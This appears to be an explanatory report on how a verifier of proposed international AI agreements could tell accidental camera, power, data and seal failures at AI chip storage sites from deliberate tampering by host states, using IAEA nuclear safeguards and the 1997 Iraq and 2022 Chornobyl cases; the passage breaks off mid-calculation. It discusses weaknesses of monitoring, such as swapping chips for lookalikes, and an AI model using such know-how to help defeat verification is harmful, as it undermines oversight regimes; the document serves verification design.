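# Distinguishing accidental monitoring failures from deliberate tampering at AI chip sites

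## Monitored AI chip storage and what counts as an anomaly

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers of the most capable models use thousands of these chips at a time, and a few companies make almost all of them. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by tracking the chips. States would gather the chips in declared places, called chip sites. The state or company that controls a site is the host. An outside body, the verifier, would watch the sites with cameras, seals and inspectors and judge whether each host keeps the agreement.

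Cameras break and power supplies fail, so any verifier will sometimes lose sight of the chips by accident. This is a benign failure. Tampering is when a host that wants to remove chips causes a failure that looks the same by interfering with the equipment, its power or its data. No monitoring regime for chips exists yet, so most of the evidence on how to tell the two apart comes from nuclear inspection, above all from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons.

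### Why the proposals gather the chips

The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the race towards AI far beyond human ability. Its article-by-article treaty text would ban training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs) and put runs above 10^22 under supervision. Enforcing these limits requires finding the computers. Chips can also be locked away, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), a report led from Oxford, emphasises that physical hardware is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms.

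Article V of the draft covers every set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state would move all such sets into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the verifier's approval. A broken chip would still count as working until the verifier had certified its destruction, so a state could not explain an empty slot just by saying that the chip had broken. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners, while smaller clusters would have to move.

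Scher and colleagues would rather govern chips remotely, through security features on the chips. They judge that today's chips are too easy to subvert, and they adopt an estimate that features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the chips need to be kept where inspectors can reach them. Gathering the chips also makes it easier for other states to disable them if the host breaks the agreement.

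### What would watch them

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier paper from the same institute, describes a system in which states declare their chips and inspectors check that a random sample is where the register lists it. Inspectors would then monitor the chips continuously, preferably with their own cameras, to catch anyone removing, adding or altering one. Both sides would monitor the gates through which equipment enters and leaves, and tamper-evident seals would show whether someone had opened a package or an enclosure. The treaty draft adds resident inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

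Similar equipment is already in wide use. According to figures cited by Scher and colleagues, the IAEA has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities worldwide. Much of this equipment can send its data off site, along with state-of-health data, a running record of the device's own condition.

The proposals are politically a long way from use. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that there was no political will to adopt their proposed agreement, and they suggested starting with voluntary disclosures between the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart rate the chip register and the monitored gates as feasible within a year or two, but they assume political commitment on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they call their assumptions very optimistic. Harack and colleagues think rules on data-centre computing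 could not be verified if states adopted them today, but could be after about five years of serious work. Checking that the chips are still in the building is simpler than verifying what they compute, and cameras and seals can do it.

### A sealed rack under two cameras

In one example, a rack of 64 chips stands in a room with two cameras. Inspectors open the rack, count the chips, check their identifiers against the register, shut the door and fix a seal across it. Both cameras cover the rack door.

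The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) has a term for each part of this arrangement. The walls and door of the rack are containment, meaning structures that keep people from reaching or moving the items unnoticed. The cameras provide surveillance, which is information that inspectors or recording devices gather by watching. The seal supports the containment by showing if somebody has opened the door, though it will not stop a person with cutters.

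The inspectors return three months later. If the seal is intact, the rack is undamaged and the cameras recorded throughout, the 64 chips from the first visit are still there and nobody has to open the rack to count them. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that what inspectors counted earlier is still present and unaltered. Without it, they would have to repeat the count at every visit.

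The layers also back each other up. If one camera fails, the other still records the door. If both fail, the seal can still show that nobody has opened the rack, but only if inspectors check more than the seal. The IAEA insists on examining the seal, the way it is attached and the container itself, because a thief who removes the back panel never touches the seal. The layers can also fail together. If both cameras stopped recording one night in April and the seal is found broken in June, the verifier has a monitoring gap, a period for which the record is missing or no longer trustworthy. The verifier can then no longer use the count from the first visit to establish what is in the rack today.

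### How chips differ from nuclear material

Proposals for monitoring AI chips use cameras and seals taken from nuclear safeguards, though these tools don't fit chips perfectly. Chips are easier to guard in one respect, because they can be counted. A plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid can never account for all of it exactly. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.3% of the material at a uranium fuel plant and about 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant, and a thief can hide a small removal within that margin. When the material comes as separate items, the IAEA expects the records to match the stock exactly. Chips are also separate items, so if the register lists 10,000 and inspectors find 9,999, the cause is a missing chip or a clerical mistake, not measurement error.

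Chips are harder to monitor in the other respects. They are small, and each is worth roughly $31,000 at 2025 prices. One person can carry several. A black market already exists. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China, and the width of that range shows how poorly anyone can track diverted chips.

The largest difference between monitoring stored chips and monitoring nuclear material is probably that chips emit no radiation. The IAEA can install passage monitors at an opening in a building to detect nuclear material passing through, even when the cameras aren't working. It can also wipe surfaces to find traces of material that has since left, but chips leave no such traces. Scher and Thiergart warn that lost chips would be hard to find because from a distance they look like any other computer part, "lacking notable physical attributes".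 A working H100 draws about 700 watts, so a power meter might register the loss of many running chips at once, but chips in storage draw no power.

A monitoring gap at a chip site is therefore worse than one at a nuclear store while it lasts, because there is no second, physical signal to rely on. It is easier to repair afterwards, because inspectors can count the chips again. But Scher and Thiergart note that ordinary serial numbers are not secure against a determined adversary, so a host might fill the slots with lookalikes. A correct count in June also cannot rule out that somebody altered the chips in April, or used them for a forbidden training run and put them back.

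A monitoring gap also matters more when more chips could have left during it. By Scher and colleagues' calculations, 100 H100s would need about 117 days to reach the banned 10^24 operations, 1,000 would need under 12 days, and 10,000 would need a little over one day.

### Discrepancies and anomalies

Nuclear inspectors use two graded terms for things that look wrong, and both also apply to AI chips. The glossary that defines them has no legal force, but it records how the inspectors' agency uses them.

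The IAEA defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency within the operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between the records and what inspectors observe or the cameras and seals indicate. At a chip site, it would be a discrepancy if the register listed 64 chips and inspectors counted 63. Most discrepancies presumably have mundane explanations. If nobody can find one, the IAEA may conclude that material is missing. A discrepancy that involves a significant difference in the inventory counts as a possible anomaly.

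An anomaly is more serious. The term covers an "unusual observable condition which might result from diversion of nuclear material" or from misuse of items under safeguards. It also covers any other problem that frustrates or restricts the agency's ability to reach a conclusion about the state. Two of the glossary's eight examples of possible anomalies bear directly on failed equipment. One is evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment, including its cameras and seals. The other is inability to attain a safeguards objective, "regardless of the reason".

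Because of those last four words, a lightning strike can produce an anomaly. Even if the host has done nothing wrong and the verifier fully believes this, the verifier cannot say that the chips are where they should be. But the clause concerns objectives rather than devices, so one dark camera over the sealed rack would not trigger it if the other camera and the seal were enough to show that nobody had opened the door.

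Calling something an anomaly is therefore not an accusation of cheating. The IAEA states that an anomaly in containment or surveillance does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and that verifying the material itself gives the final answer.

### What the proposals do about failing equipment

The chip proposals give much less guidance on this. The treaty draft's articles on chip sites, monitoring, inspections and disputes list "tamper-proof cameras" among the possible methods, but they contain no rule for a camera that stops recording or a seal that is found broken. The closest provision, a paragraph of Article VII, requires the host to switch the chips off if the verifier judges that its current methods cannot give enough assurance that the chips are not doing forbidden work. Inspectors or other approved means must then confirm that the chips stay off.

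The shutdown rule resembles the IAEA's no-fault clause, since it depends on what the verifier knows rather than on who is to blame. It is disproportionate for an accident such as a broken camera, because shutting down a commercial data centre would cost an honest host a lot of money. It also does little about removal, because inspectors can only confirm that the chips still on site are switched off.

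The other route is Article XI, which lets any state raise a concern about an "ambiguous situation". The host must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but by the same arithmetic as above, about 2,300 H100s could complete a banned training run in five days if a hidden facility were ready to receive them. Such a facility would take time and money to prepare, so this scenario is a worst case.

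Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is a well-resourced state. They treat tamper-evident seals as a way to catch violators and note that seals must be backed by enforcement. Their entry on security cameras explains what the cameras are for but not what to do when one fails. Harack and colleagues assume that every verification tool is imperfect and recommend combining tools so that each makes up for the weaknesses of another. The sealed rack works on that principle, which gives less protection when one event can disable several tools at once.

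### Accusing the honest, excusing the cheat

A verifier that finds a gap can err by accusing an honest host (a type I error) or by excusing a cheating one (a type II error). The IAEA uses both terms in its accounting, which starts from the assumption that nothing is missing. The probability of rejecting that assumption when it is true is the false alarm probability, α, which the agency generally keeps very small, for example at 1%. The probability of accepting it when it is false is the non-detection probability, β.

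A recount shows how β works in practice. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items in the store and D is the number that would have to be missing for the theft to matter. Suppose a site holds 10,000 chips and the verifier accepts a 5% chance of missing a theft. If the theft that matters is 100 chips, inspectors must check 296 of them at random. If it is 16 chips, they must check 1,708. Small thefts are expensive to rule out. The formula also assumes that an inspector who looks at a slot always knows whether a real chip is in it, and lookalikes would undermine exactly that.

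Under the treaty draft, a host wrongly found in violation could lose its hardware or face sanctions, and as a last resort the draft permits other states to sabotage or bomb facilities that are working towards superintelligence. A verifier that excuses too much teaches the host that it can disable cameras without penalty. For any given body of evidence, guarding harder against one of these errors makes the other more likely, so reducing both requires better evidence.

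The verifier's third option is to reach no conclusion until it has counted again, and the IAEA's second kind of anomaly is meant for that situation. This works as long as gaps are rare enough for inspectors to follow up on each one.

The 1% figure applies to tests on measurements, for which the agency has long records of how much results vary when no one is cheating. It does not carry over to cameras. To set a false alarm rate for camera outages, a verifier would first have to know how often cameras go dark without tampering.

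## Camera outages, power cuts and lost data

A verifier has to identify the type of outage before it can count innocent ones. A camera above a rack door can lose its view, its power, the correct time, its stored files or its link to the verifier. Each loss leaves different traces. Some traces point to worn-out equipment and some to a person, but many could come from either.

### One image from lens to reviewer

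Suppose a camera above the sealed rack takes a picture. The IAEA's handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes what happens next. The camera's electronics turn the picture into a digital file, compress it, and add a digital signature, a string of digits computed from the file and a secret key inside the camera. They also encrypt the file so that outsiders cannot read it. One copy stays in the camera housing. If the host allows a remote link, another copy goes to a collecting unit at the site and then to Vienna by telephone line, broadband or satellite. Software there checks for missing images, and inspectors review the ones that have arrived.

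The camera also records its temperature and humidity, battery level, free storage space, number of recordings, any faults, and any sign that somebody has opened the housing. IAEA computers fetch these state-of-health data every night from systems with a remote link, and technicians review them daily, though the review can be up to three working days late. For systems without a link, technicians read the data during a visit or soon afterwards. Inspectors review the images at intervals of weeks. This schedule would be too slow for chip sites, because 10,000 diverted H100s could finish a banned training run before anyone read the fault report.

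A camera's condition before it fails is often the best clue to the cause. If the battery holds a little less charge each week, or the temperature inside the housing climbs steadily until the camera stops, wear is the likely explanation. Such a slow decline is fairly good evidence against tampering. A sudden failure is only weak evidence of tampering, because a blown fuse or a lightning strike would look the same as a cut cable.

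Under IAEA rules, inspectors may base conclusions about a facility only on verification data, such as images, seal readings and radiation measurements. They use state-of-health data, such as battery logs, to plan visits and repairs, unless a system's designers have classified some of them as verification data. A chip agreement should classify state-of-health data as verification data from the start. Otherwise a host could object during a dispute that a battery log is not evidence. But the host should not be able to read the log as it comes in. The IAEA wants fault reports kept confidential until technicians have dealt with the fault, because a report of a failing battery shows where the equipment is vulnerable.

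### Dark and blocked views

A working camera can deliver files on time with valid signatures even when the pictures are black or show only the side of a crate. The IAEA warns that a loss of light makes surveillance inconclusive, and it has developed a battery-powered LED lamp to back up the room lights. In 2011 it was also working on a laser range finder to help detect tampering in front of the lens.

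When lights fail by accident, usually either one tube flickers for a while and dies while the others stay on, or the room goes dark with the rest of the building. An accidental obstruction tends to match an activity the host has declared, such as a delivery, and ends when the work does. It is more suspicious if every lamp in one room goes out between two pictures while the corridor stays lit, or if an obstruction hides little besides the rack door. In those cases, the pictures on either side of the gap matter most. The IAEA sets the interval between pictures so that any removal would appear in at least two of them, so the last clear image was usually taken shortly before the view was lost.

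Iraq in 1997 is the best-documented case of a host interfering with the view of monitoring cameras. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and a commission called UNSCOM checked that it did. UNSCOM also placed cameras and air samplers in ordinary factories, because some of their machinery could make either aspirin or mustard gas. On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer admit American inspectors, and inspections stopped within days.

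On 5 November Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, wrote to the Security Council. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Suspects Iraq of Using Halt in Inspections to Hide Equipment*, he complained that Iraq had apparently moved "significant pieces of dual-capable equipment" out of the cameras' view, and thought that it could also be tampering with the cameras. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) summarises the same letter more firmly, stating that tampering had taken place.

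Iraq answered the next day with a statement by its foreign minister, Mohammed Said Al-Sahaf, which Hasan (1997) passed on in *Letter dated 6 November 1997 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*. Al-Sahaf admitted that Iraq had moved equipment and said it feared an American attack like the 1993 missile strike on its Al-Nida' plant. He promised to return everything and to use none of it for forbidden work. He denied that anyone had tampered with the cameras, but wrote that a rocket engine exploding on a test stand at Al-Mu'tasim had damaged one UN camera.

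A verifier can test Iraq's claim of an explosion. A blast leaves debris and damages other equipment nearby (the minister mentioned Iraqi cameras), and the last pictures from the damaged camera should show an engine test in progress. The timing of the report counts against Iraq. The letter gives no date for the explosion, and Iraq's official notice to the inspectors is dated 6 November, a day after Butler complained. A notice sent before the complaint would have been much better evidence.

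By 7 November Iraq was turning the lights back on at sites where the screens had gone dark, and Charles Duelfer, Butler's deputy, told reporters that "there was nothing there". The United Nations' *Press Briefing by Special Commission on Iraqi Disarmament* (1997) also records that some cameras now showed sandbags where they had shown equipment the day before. Butler did not know whether the equipment was behind the sandbags or gone, or how many other sites were still affected. On 6 and 7 November, Iraq blocked the teams that went to investigate, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 7 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997).

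The failures across sites pointed more strongly to tampering than the pictures from any single site, which could have had an innocent explanation, since lamps fail and people stack sandbags when they expect an air raid. Views failed at more than one site within the same few days, during a political confrontation, while Iraq was turning away the inspectors who could have checked in person. Iraq had also admitted moving the equipment. When Butler asked on 26 November for details of the items Iraq had removed, Iraq replied two days later that the information was not necessary.

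After the inspectors returned, UNSCOM's *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) reported that the equipment was back in place at every facility they had visited so far. They had found no evidence of misuse, apart from one possible case at a chemical plant that they were still investigating. In January 1998 Butler confirmed that UNSCOM had no direct evidence of prohibited use.

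Iraq blocked the view deliberately, but its explanation for doing so may still have been true. The later inspections could not fully settle this. Butler had said that some sites could start chemical weapons work within days, and monitoring inspections did not resume until 22 November. Inspectors could see that a machine was back in its place, but they had much less evidence of what it had done in the meantime. A verifier would face the same difficulty with chips that were hidden behind sandbags for three weeks and then returned to view.

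### Power cuts

A power cut is probably the explanation hosts will offer most often, and it is one of the easier ones to test because inspection cameras have backup power. One IAEA server for up to six cameras had a backup supply that kept the whole system running for about 48 hours, and a portable model could run on its batteries for up to 100 days. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016), an article in the IAEA's magazine, describes a newer generation of cameras whose batteries also last for extended periods.

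If a chip site accidentally loses power for an hour, the camera should log the loss of outside power, its battery level should fall a little, and it should keep taking pictures on schedule. The pictures may well be black, because the lamps in the room usually have no batteries, and they may reach the verifier late, because the site's network equipment has also lost power.

If a camera's pictures stop when the power is cut, the power cut alone does not explain the gap, because the camera should have switched to its battery. The verifier would check the earlier state-of-health data. If the battery had been weak for weeks, the host's explanation is plausible. If it was full the night before, the explanation is still possible, because batteries sometimes fail without warning, but it requires the power and the battery to have failed at the same time.

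Laboratory tests help in judging whether a smaller disturbance could have stopped a camera. *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, describes an independent laboratory's trials of the IAEA's first digital cameras. The cameras kept working through power interruptions of up to a second and through 2,000-volt surges that imitated lightning. They lost no data at temperatures from −40 to 55 °C. Bursts of very fast electrical pulses stopped the system at 900 volts, but not at 750. Given these results, a host that blamed an outage on a fault in heavy electrical machinery nearby would be more believable than one that blamed a half-second flicker or a hot night. The figures apply to models from about 2000, so a chip verifier would need to test its own cameras to the same limits before installing them, and could then use the results as evidence if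 the cause of an outage were disputed.

A power cut is also the standard example of a common-cause failure. It can knock out the lights and the network at once, and both cameras too if their batteries are old. Losing both cameras is then no more suspicious than losing one. The IAEA therefore often uses two devices that do not fail in the same way, such as a camera and a seal, to cover the routes by which hard-to-reach material could leave.

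Records from outside the site can confirm or contradict the host's account. The grid operator knows when a line lost power and which customers it served. If the whole district went dark at 02:14 and the camera logged a loss of outside power at the same time, the records support the host's account. If the line was live all night, the power was lost inside the site. The host's claim of a grid failure would then be false, but the outage could still be an accident, since a site's own switchgear can trip. Ten thousand working H100s draw about 7 megawatts, so a sudden stop should be visible in the operator's figures, but those figures would barely change if a store of switched-off chips lost power.

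In many countries the state that hosts the chips also owns the power grid or can pressure its operator. A verifier would therefore want evidence of a power cut that the host cannot easily alter, such as night-time satellite images of the district or the records of a foreign company on the same power line.

### Wrong times and damaged files

Every picture needs a reliable time, because a picture of a closed door is useless if nobody knows when it was taken. Ordinary clocks drift steadily. A clock that gains a second a day will be about a minute and a half fast after three months, and the verifier can correct the time of every picture by comparing the camera's clock with the collecting unit's. Two cameras that record the same lamp turning on provide another check. A sudden jump in the time is more worrying. The camera may have restarted and fallen back to a default date, in which case the log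 should show the restart, or someone may have changed the setting.

The IAEA's first digital cameras had a series of such jumps, and Pepper and colleagues describe how long it took to explain them. The agency approved the cameras in July 1998, after field tests in which one unit corrupted its data, apparently because of bad grounding. Over the following year, more units occasionally failed, putting wrong dates and times on their images and losing their internal settings. The designer suspected an oscillator circuit and issued corrected software in December 1999, but cameras with the new software failed in the same way between March and June 2000.

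Engineers then tested the cameras with magnetic pulses, electrical disturbances and communication faults, but none of these produced the symptoms. In August 2000 the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, bombarded a camera with neutrons and reproduced all the symptoms. Neutrons from nearby nuclear material had been disturbing the memory chips. The IAEA had never mentioned radiation in its specifications, and during 2000 it had installed cameras in places with high neutron doses.

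Wrong dates, lost settings and corrupted files look like tampering. The IAEA took about two years to find a physical cause that produced the same symptoms in a laboratory, and that finding cleared the hosts. A verifier can get an earlier hint by checking whether the same camera model fails in the same way under different hosts. If it does, the fault is probably in the camera. If the failure happens at only one site, the cause could be the host or something about the place. Chip sites have no reactors or spent fuel, so this particular cause should be rare there. But unknown faults in new equipment will be fairly common, and they will be worst in the first years of an agreement, when the verifier has the least experience.

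A valid digital signature on the 02:10 picture shows that the file came from a device with that camera's key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. If the signed data include a counter or a time, the signature also shows that the file is not a copy of an older picture. The IAEA treats this kind of authentication as its most important security requirement for monitoring data.

But a signature covers only the file it belongs to. It cannot show that the scene was genuine, since a picture of a sandbag can have a valid signature. It also cannot show why a picture is missing, because there is no file to check. The IAEA's list of security services separates integrity, which means that nobody has changed the data, from availability, which means that the system is operating and that no interference has stopped it. Stronger cryptography improves integrity but does almost nothing for availability.

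An invalid signature is ambiguous too, because one wrong bit on a worn memory card makes the check fail just as a forgery would. Accidental damage tends to be scattered over the whole period and to come with other storage errors. If a file was corrupted in transmission, the camera's copy will still be valid. The failure is more suspicious when only the files from one important hour fail the check and the camera's copies have the same defect as the transmitted ones.

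Pictures without a valid signature may be a sign that someone has tampered with the camera. Fournier describes a mechanism that protects the newer cameras' secret keys and reacts when someone interferes with the housing, and one of the IAEA's electronic seals erases its keys if anyone opens it. If a camera with such a mechanism stops signing, the verifier should examine its housing before looking for a software fault.

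### Missing images, full storage and broken links

If a camera randomly loses one picture in a thousand, the missing ones will be scattered over months, and thirty consecutive losses will practically never happen by chance. A run of thirty missing pictures therefore almost certainly has a single cause, which the verifier can look for in the log. A counter in the signed data that numbers each picture would narrow the search. If the picture before the gap is number 4,117 and the next is number 4,118, the camera took no pictures in between, perhaps because it had no power. If the next is number 4,148, the camera took thirty pictures that later went missing. A failing memory card could still be the cause, but the verifier would now investigate the storage rather than the camera. A missing storage unit is more serious, as at Karaj, an Iranian centrifuge workshop where inspectors could not recover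 one camera's recording in 2021.

Full storage is the easiest failure to foresee because the state-of-health data show the free space shrinking. A card that fills up is therefore usually the verifier's own mistake. A two-gigabyte card in one of the IAEA's older cameras held up to 150,000 images, enough for nearly three years at one image every ten minutes, 104 days at one a minute, or less than two days at one a second. Some cameras also take extra pictures when something moves, so a busy month can fill a card early, but the pictures will then show the traffic.

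A broken link leaves the least evidence at the time but often does the least harm. Headquarters receives nothing and cannot tell whether a cable has broken, the telephone company's service has failed or the camera is gone. If only the link has failed, the camera keeps storing pictures. When the link is restored, those pictures should arrive with valid signatures and unbroken numbering. If they do, the data was only delayed and monitoring had no gap. If pictures from the outage do not exist, something besides the link also failed.

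On 8 March 2022 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, announced that the agency had lost remote data transmission from its monitoring systems at Chornobyl, in Ukraine. The plant's reactors have long been shut, but the site holds a large amount of spent nuclear fuel. Russian troops had occupied it on 24 February, the first day of the invasion. On 9 March the site lost its connection to the electricity grid and had to run on diesel generators for several days.

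The data stopped before the grid connection failed, so the power cut was not the original cause, though it may have prolonged the outage. Someone who read about both events later might assume that the cut had caused the data loss. In late April, after the Russian troops had left, an IAEA mission travelled to the site, and its tasks included repairing the link.

In Iraq, the cameras and links worked well enough to deliver pictures, but the host had arranged for them to show sandbags. The host also controlled the building and could have ended the uncertainty in an afternoon by letting the inspectors in. At Chornobyl, the pictures stopped coming, which by itself gave no information about the fuel. Ukraine had signed the safeguards agreement but no longer controlled the site, so nobody could reasonably treat the lost data as evidence of Ukrainian cheating.

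Chornobyl also shows that knowing a failure was deliberate can be of little help. An occupying army might cut a data line for military reasons unrelated to nuclear fuel, just as Iraq might have hidden machinery to protect it from American missiles. In both cases the verifier had to go to the site to find out whether anything had been removed or used for a forbidden purpose.

### Chips that do not answer

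A location check could also help confirm where a chip is, using the kind of on-chip security features that Scher and colleagues favour. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key in its hardware and returns. The server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It is normally much closer, because real networks are slower than light.

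Signed replies cannot show whether stored chips are still in place, because a chip without power cannot sign anything. A battery-powered tag on the rack could reply instead, but its reply would show only where the tag is. Inspectors could have the host switch on a random sample of the stored chips at each visit. This would check the chips' keys and expose any lookalikes in the sample, but only on the day of the visit. Between visits, monitoring of stored chips depends entirely on the cameras and seals.

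A fast reply from a running chip is strong evidence that the chip is near, provided that nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply shows very little, because network congestion, like distance, delays signals. A missing reply is even more ambiguous, because the chip may be on its way to another country, its server may be restarting, or a technician may have changed a firewall rule.

Such failures would be common at a large site. If 1% of checks failed for ordinary reasons and the verifier checked 10,000 chips every hour, it would have about 100 missing replies an hour and 2,400 a day. It could not investigate each one, so it would have to look for patterns. When all the chips behind one network switch stop replying together and resume together, the switch is the likely cause. A chip that does not reply for a week while others in the same server do is either broken or gone. A power meter helps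 a little. If the server's power use falls by one chip's share when the chip stops replying, the chip has stopped working or been removed. If power use does not change, the fault is probably in the communication.

When a camera's link fails, the camera stores its pictures and the verifier can collect them later. A chip cannot make up for a missed location check afterwards, because the check depends on its timing. The chip could keep a signed log showing that it was running through the outage, but the log would not show where it was.

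## Seal alarms and broken seals

An inspector checking the seal on a rack of stored chips has to establish that it is the original seal and that it is intact. One type of bolt seal that the IAEA uses on underwater containers of spent nuclear fuel lets inspectors check these separately. It contains a random pattern of metal discs that identifies the bolt, and a brittle part that snaps if somebody tries to remove it. The inspector sends sound pulses through the bolt and compares the echoes with a recording made at installation. The echoes still identify the bolt if the brittle part has snapped.

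A genuine seal that is broken may well have an innocent cause, since trolleys, rust and careless workers all break seals. An intact seal that is not the one the inspectors attached almost never has an innocent cause, because accidents do not swap one seal for another. The main exception is a clerical mistake, such as a reference image filed under the wrong number, and the verifier can check its own files for that before it asks the host anything.

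### Metal cap seals

The IAEA's traditional seal is a small copper and brass cap dating from the 1960s. The inspector passes a wire through the door and the frame, then snaps a double copper cap onto the base to close the loop. According to the IAEA's *Small device, big effect*, the cap and the base have unique markings on their inner surfaces. At a later visit, the inspector removes the seal and takes it to Vienna, where staff compare the scratches and solder smears inside the cap with an image taken before installation.

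The examination depends heavily on judgement. According to Nuclear Engineering International, about two staff members do the work, looking at each returned seal and feeling it for signs of tampering. One specialist calls the process "relatively subjective". The IAEA verified over 17,000 seals of all kinds in 2021. If most of them were metal caps, each examiner would have handled more than 30 per working day, so some misreadings are likely.

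At a chip site, the most likely innocent break is a wire that snags when a technician pushes a trolley past the rack or pulls a cable through. A wire that breaks under a load usually stretches and thins near the break, while a cutting tool tends to leave flattened ends. A trolley may also leave a scrape on the rack at the same height. Corrosion weakens a wire slowly and leaves deposits around the break. It would be plausible in a damp cellar but odd in a dry, air-conditioned store, unless the neighbouring seals had corroded too. Rough handling on the way to Vienna can also dent a seal's cap, so inspectors should photograph every seal before they remove it.

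All this evidence can show how the wire broke but not why, since a person can drag a trolley into a wire on purpose. Camera pictures and work records are better evidence of intent. If the pictures show a technician hitting the rack at 10:20 during a delivery the host had declared, and the host reported the break at 10:45, an accident is by far the best explanation.

A metal cap seal does not record when it was broken. If inspectors attached it in March and find it broken in June, the break could have happened at any time in between, and without camera images the monitoring gap covers all three months. Laboratory examination adds a further delay, because a seal that looked fine to the inspector in June may fail the examination in July. The IAEA has wanted for some time to check passive seals on site, and has since presented a field verifiable passive seal, no larger than a coin, that inspectors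 check with a handheld device. A chip verifier should use a similar seal from the start, because inspectors would learn of a problem while still beside the rack and could count the chips at once.

### Fibre-optic loop seals

The COBRA seal replaces the metal wire with a loop of many thin plastic fibres. Closing it cuts some of the fibres at random. When an inspector shines a light into one end of the loop, the uncut fibres form a pattern of bright dots that is unique to that seal. Inspectors photograph the pattern at installation and again at the next visit, then compare the two images. Newer versions also have reflective metal particles moulded into the body, which give a second pattern to check.

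Many false alarms from such a seal are probably reading errors. Dirt on the fibre ends hides some dots, and a badly aligned reader shifts or dims all of them. Inspectors can check for these errors by cleaning the seal and reading it again, preferably with another reader. If the missing dots come back, the seal was not broken.

Real damage can also be accidental. A closing door can crush part of the loop, and heat or age can cloud the plastic. Crushing should darken some dots while the others stay in place, and the inspector should find a kink in the cable where something could have pinched it. Clouding should dim the whole pattern gradually, at about the same rate as other seals of the same age in the same room. Neither kind of damage should create bright dots where the reference image has none, so new dots suggest a different seal unless the reference image was poor. If the dots have changed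 but the particles in the body still match, the body is genuine and the verifier should examine the loop.

According to *IAEA Safeguards*, an issue of the agency's magazine, the IAEA deploys about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, typically with metal caps to improve reliability. The pairing also helps explain an alarm. If the COBRA image does not match but the metal cap on the same door is genuine and whole, the likely cause is a misreading or local damage. If both loops have broken, something pulled or cut them, and the verifier has to find out whether it was a trolley or a person opening the door.

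### Electronic seals

The IAEA's current electronic seal, the EOSS, checks for breaks without an inspector present by sending a pulse of laser light around a fibre loop about eight times a second. Whenever the light stops coming back, the seal records the date, time and duration of the interruption. An inspector can read this log with a dedicated device, or headquarters can query the seal remotely and compare the entries with camera pictures.

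The log records when each opening began and how long it lasted, so inspectors can use it to answer many questions that a broken wire alone can't. Suppose it shows that the loop on rack 12 was open for 22 minutes from 14:05 on 3 April. If the host had declared a repair to rack 13 for that afternoon, and the pictures show a technician opening the wrong door, noticing, and closing it again, the opening was real but innocent. A 22-minute opening at 03:00, with no declared work, would be much harder to explain as an accident.

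Mistakes will be more frequent if the host's own staff handle the seals. The IAEA already lets operators attach an EOSS, provided that inspectors verify it before anyone removes it. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) concerns a planned Swedish store for spent fuel, where someone would have to seal and unseal transport casks about once a day for several decades. Sending an inspector each time would be onerous. A working data centre has the same problem on a larger scale, since technicians replace faulty parts all the time. Chips in long-term storage rarely need attention, so their seals should stay closed.

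Some log entries appear even though nobody has opened the seal. A sharp bend in the fibre can block the light, and a connector can come loose briefly when cooling fans vibrate or when metal parts expand and shrink with temperature. These faults tend to repeat, so a verifier might find dozens of interruptions of a fraction of a second on several seals in the same row, all shortly after the cooling system starts. Nobody can open a rack, remove chips and close it again that quickly, but inspectors should still examine the cable, because a brief interruption could be a sign that somebody has handled it.

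Seals can also fail because their batteries run out. The EOSS runs on two lithium cells that last about two years. IAEA staff change them, so if a seal runs flat on schedule, the verifier is at fault. A separate emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, lets the seal erase its keys after a break-in even when the main batteries are dead. A flat seal that still has its keys has probably just run out of power, although it may have no record of the loop since then. A seal without keys is more serious. A heavy blow could conceivably erase them by tripping one of the switches that guard the housing, but it should also leave a dent.

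A seal that stops reporting may still be closed. Up to 32 EOSS seals can share a single connection, so one bad plug can cut off 32 racks at once. Each seal should keep its own log and send it when the connection returns, as a camera should after its link fails. The IAEA also has a seal that reports by radio, and in a room full of metal racks, moving a cabinet could block its signal.

### Choosing how sensitive to be

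The designer of a seal reader must decide how much change should trigger an alarm. A low threshold catches more openings but also raises more false alarms. Makers of fibre-optic fence alarms face the same choice. International Security Journal's *Future Fibre Technologies*, though it reads like promotion for one manufacturer, acknowledges that these systems struggle to be highly sensitive without overwhelming operators with irrelevant events.

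An example with invented figures shows the size of the effect. A chip site has 500 sealed racks, and inspectors read every seal four times a year, which makes 2,000 readings. The reader compares each seal with its reference image and gives a difference score, where 0 means identical. Dirt, ageing and imperfect alignment give untouched seals an average score of 10, with a standard deviation of 4. Seals that somebody has opened and closed again average 30, with a standard deviation of 6. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve. If the alarm sounds above a threshold T, the two error probabilities are

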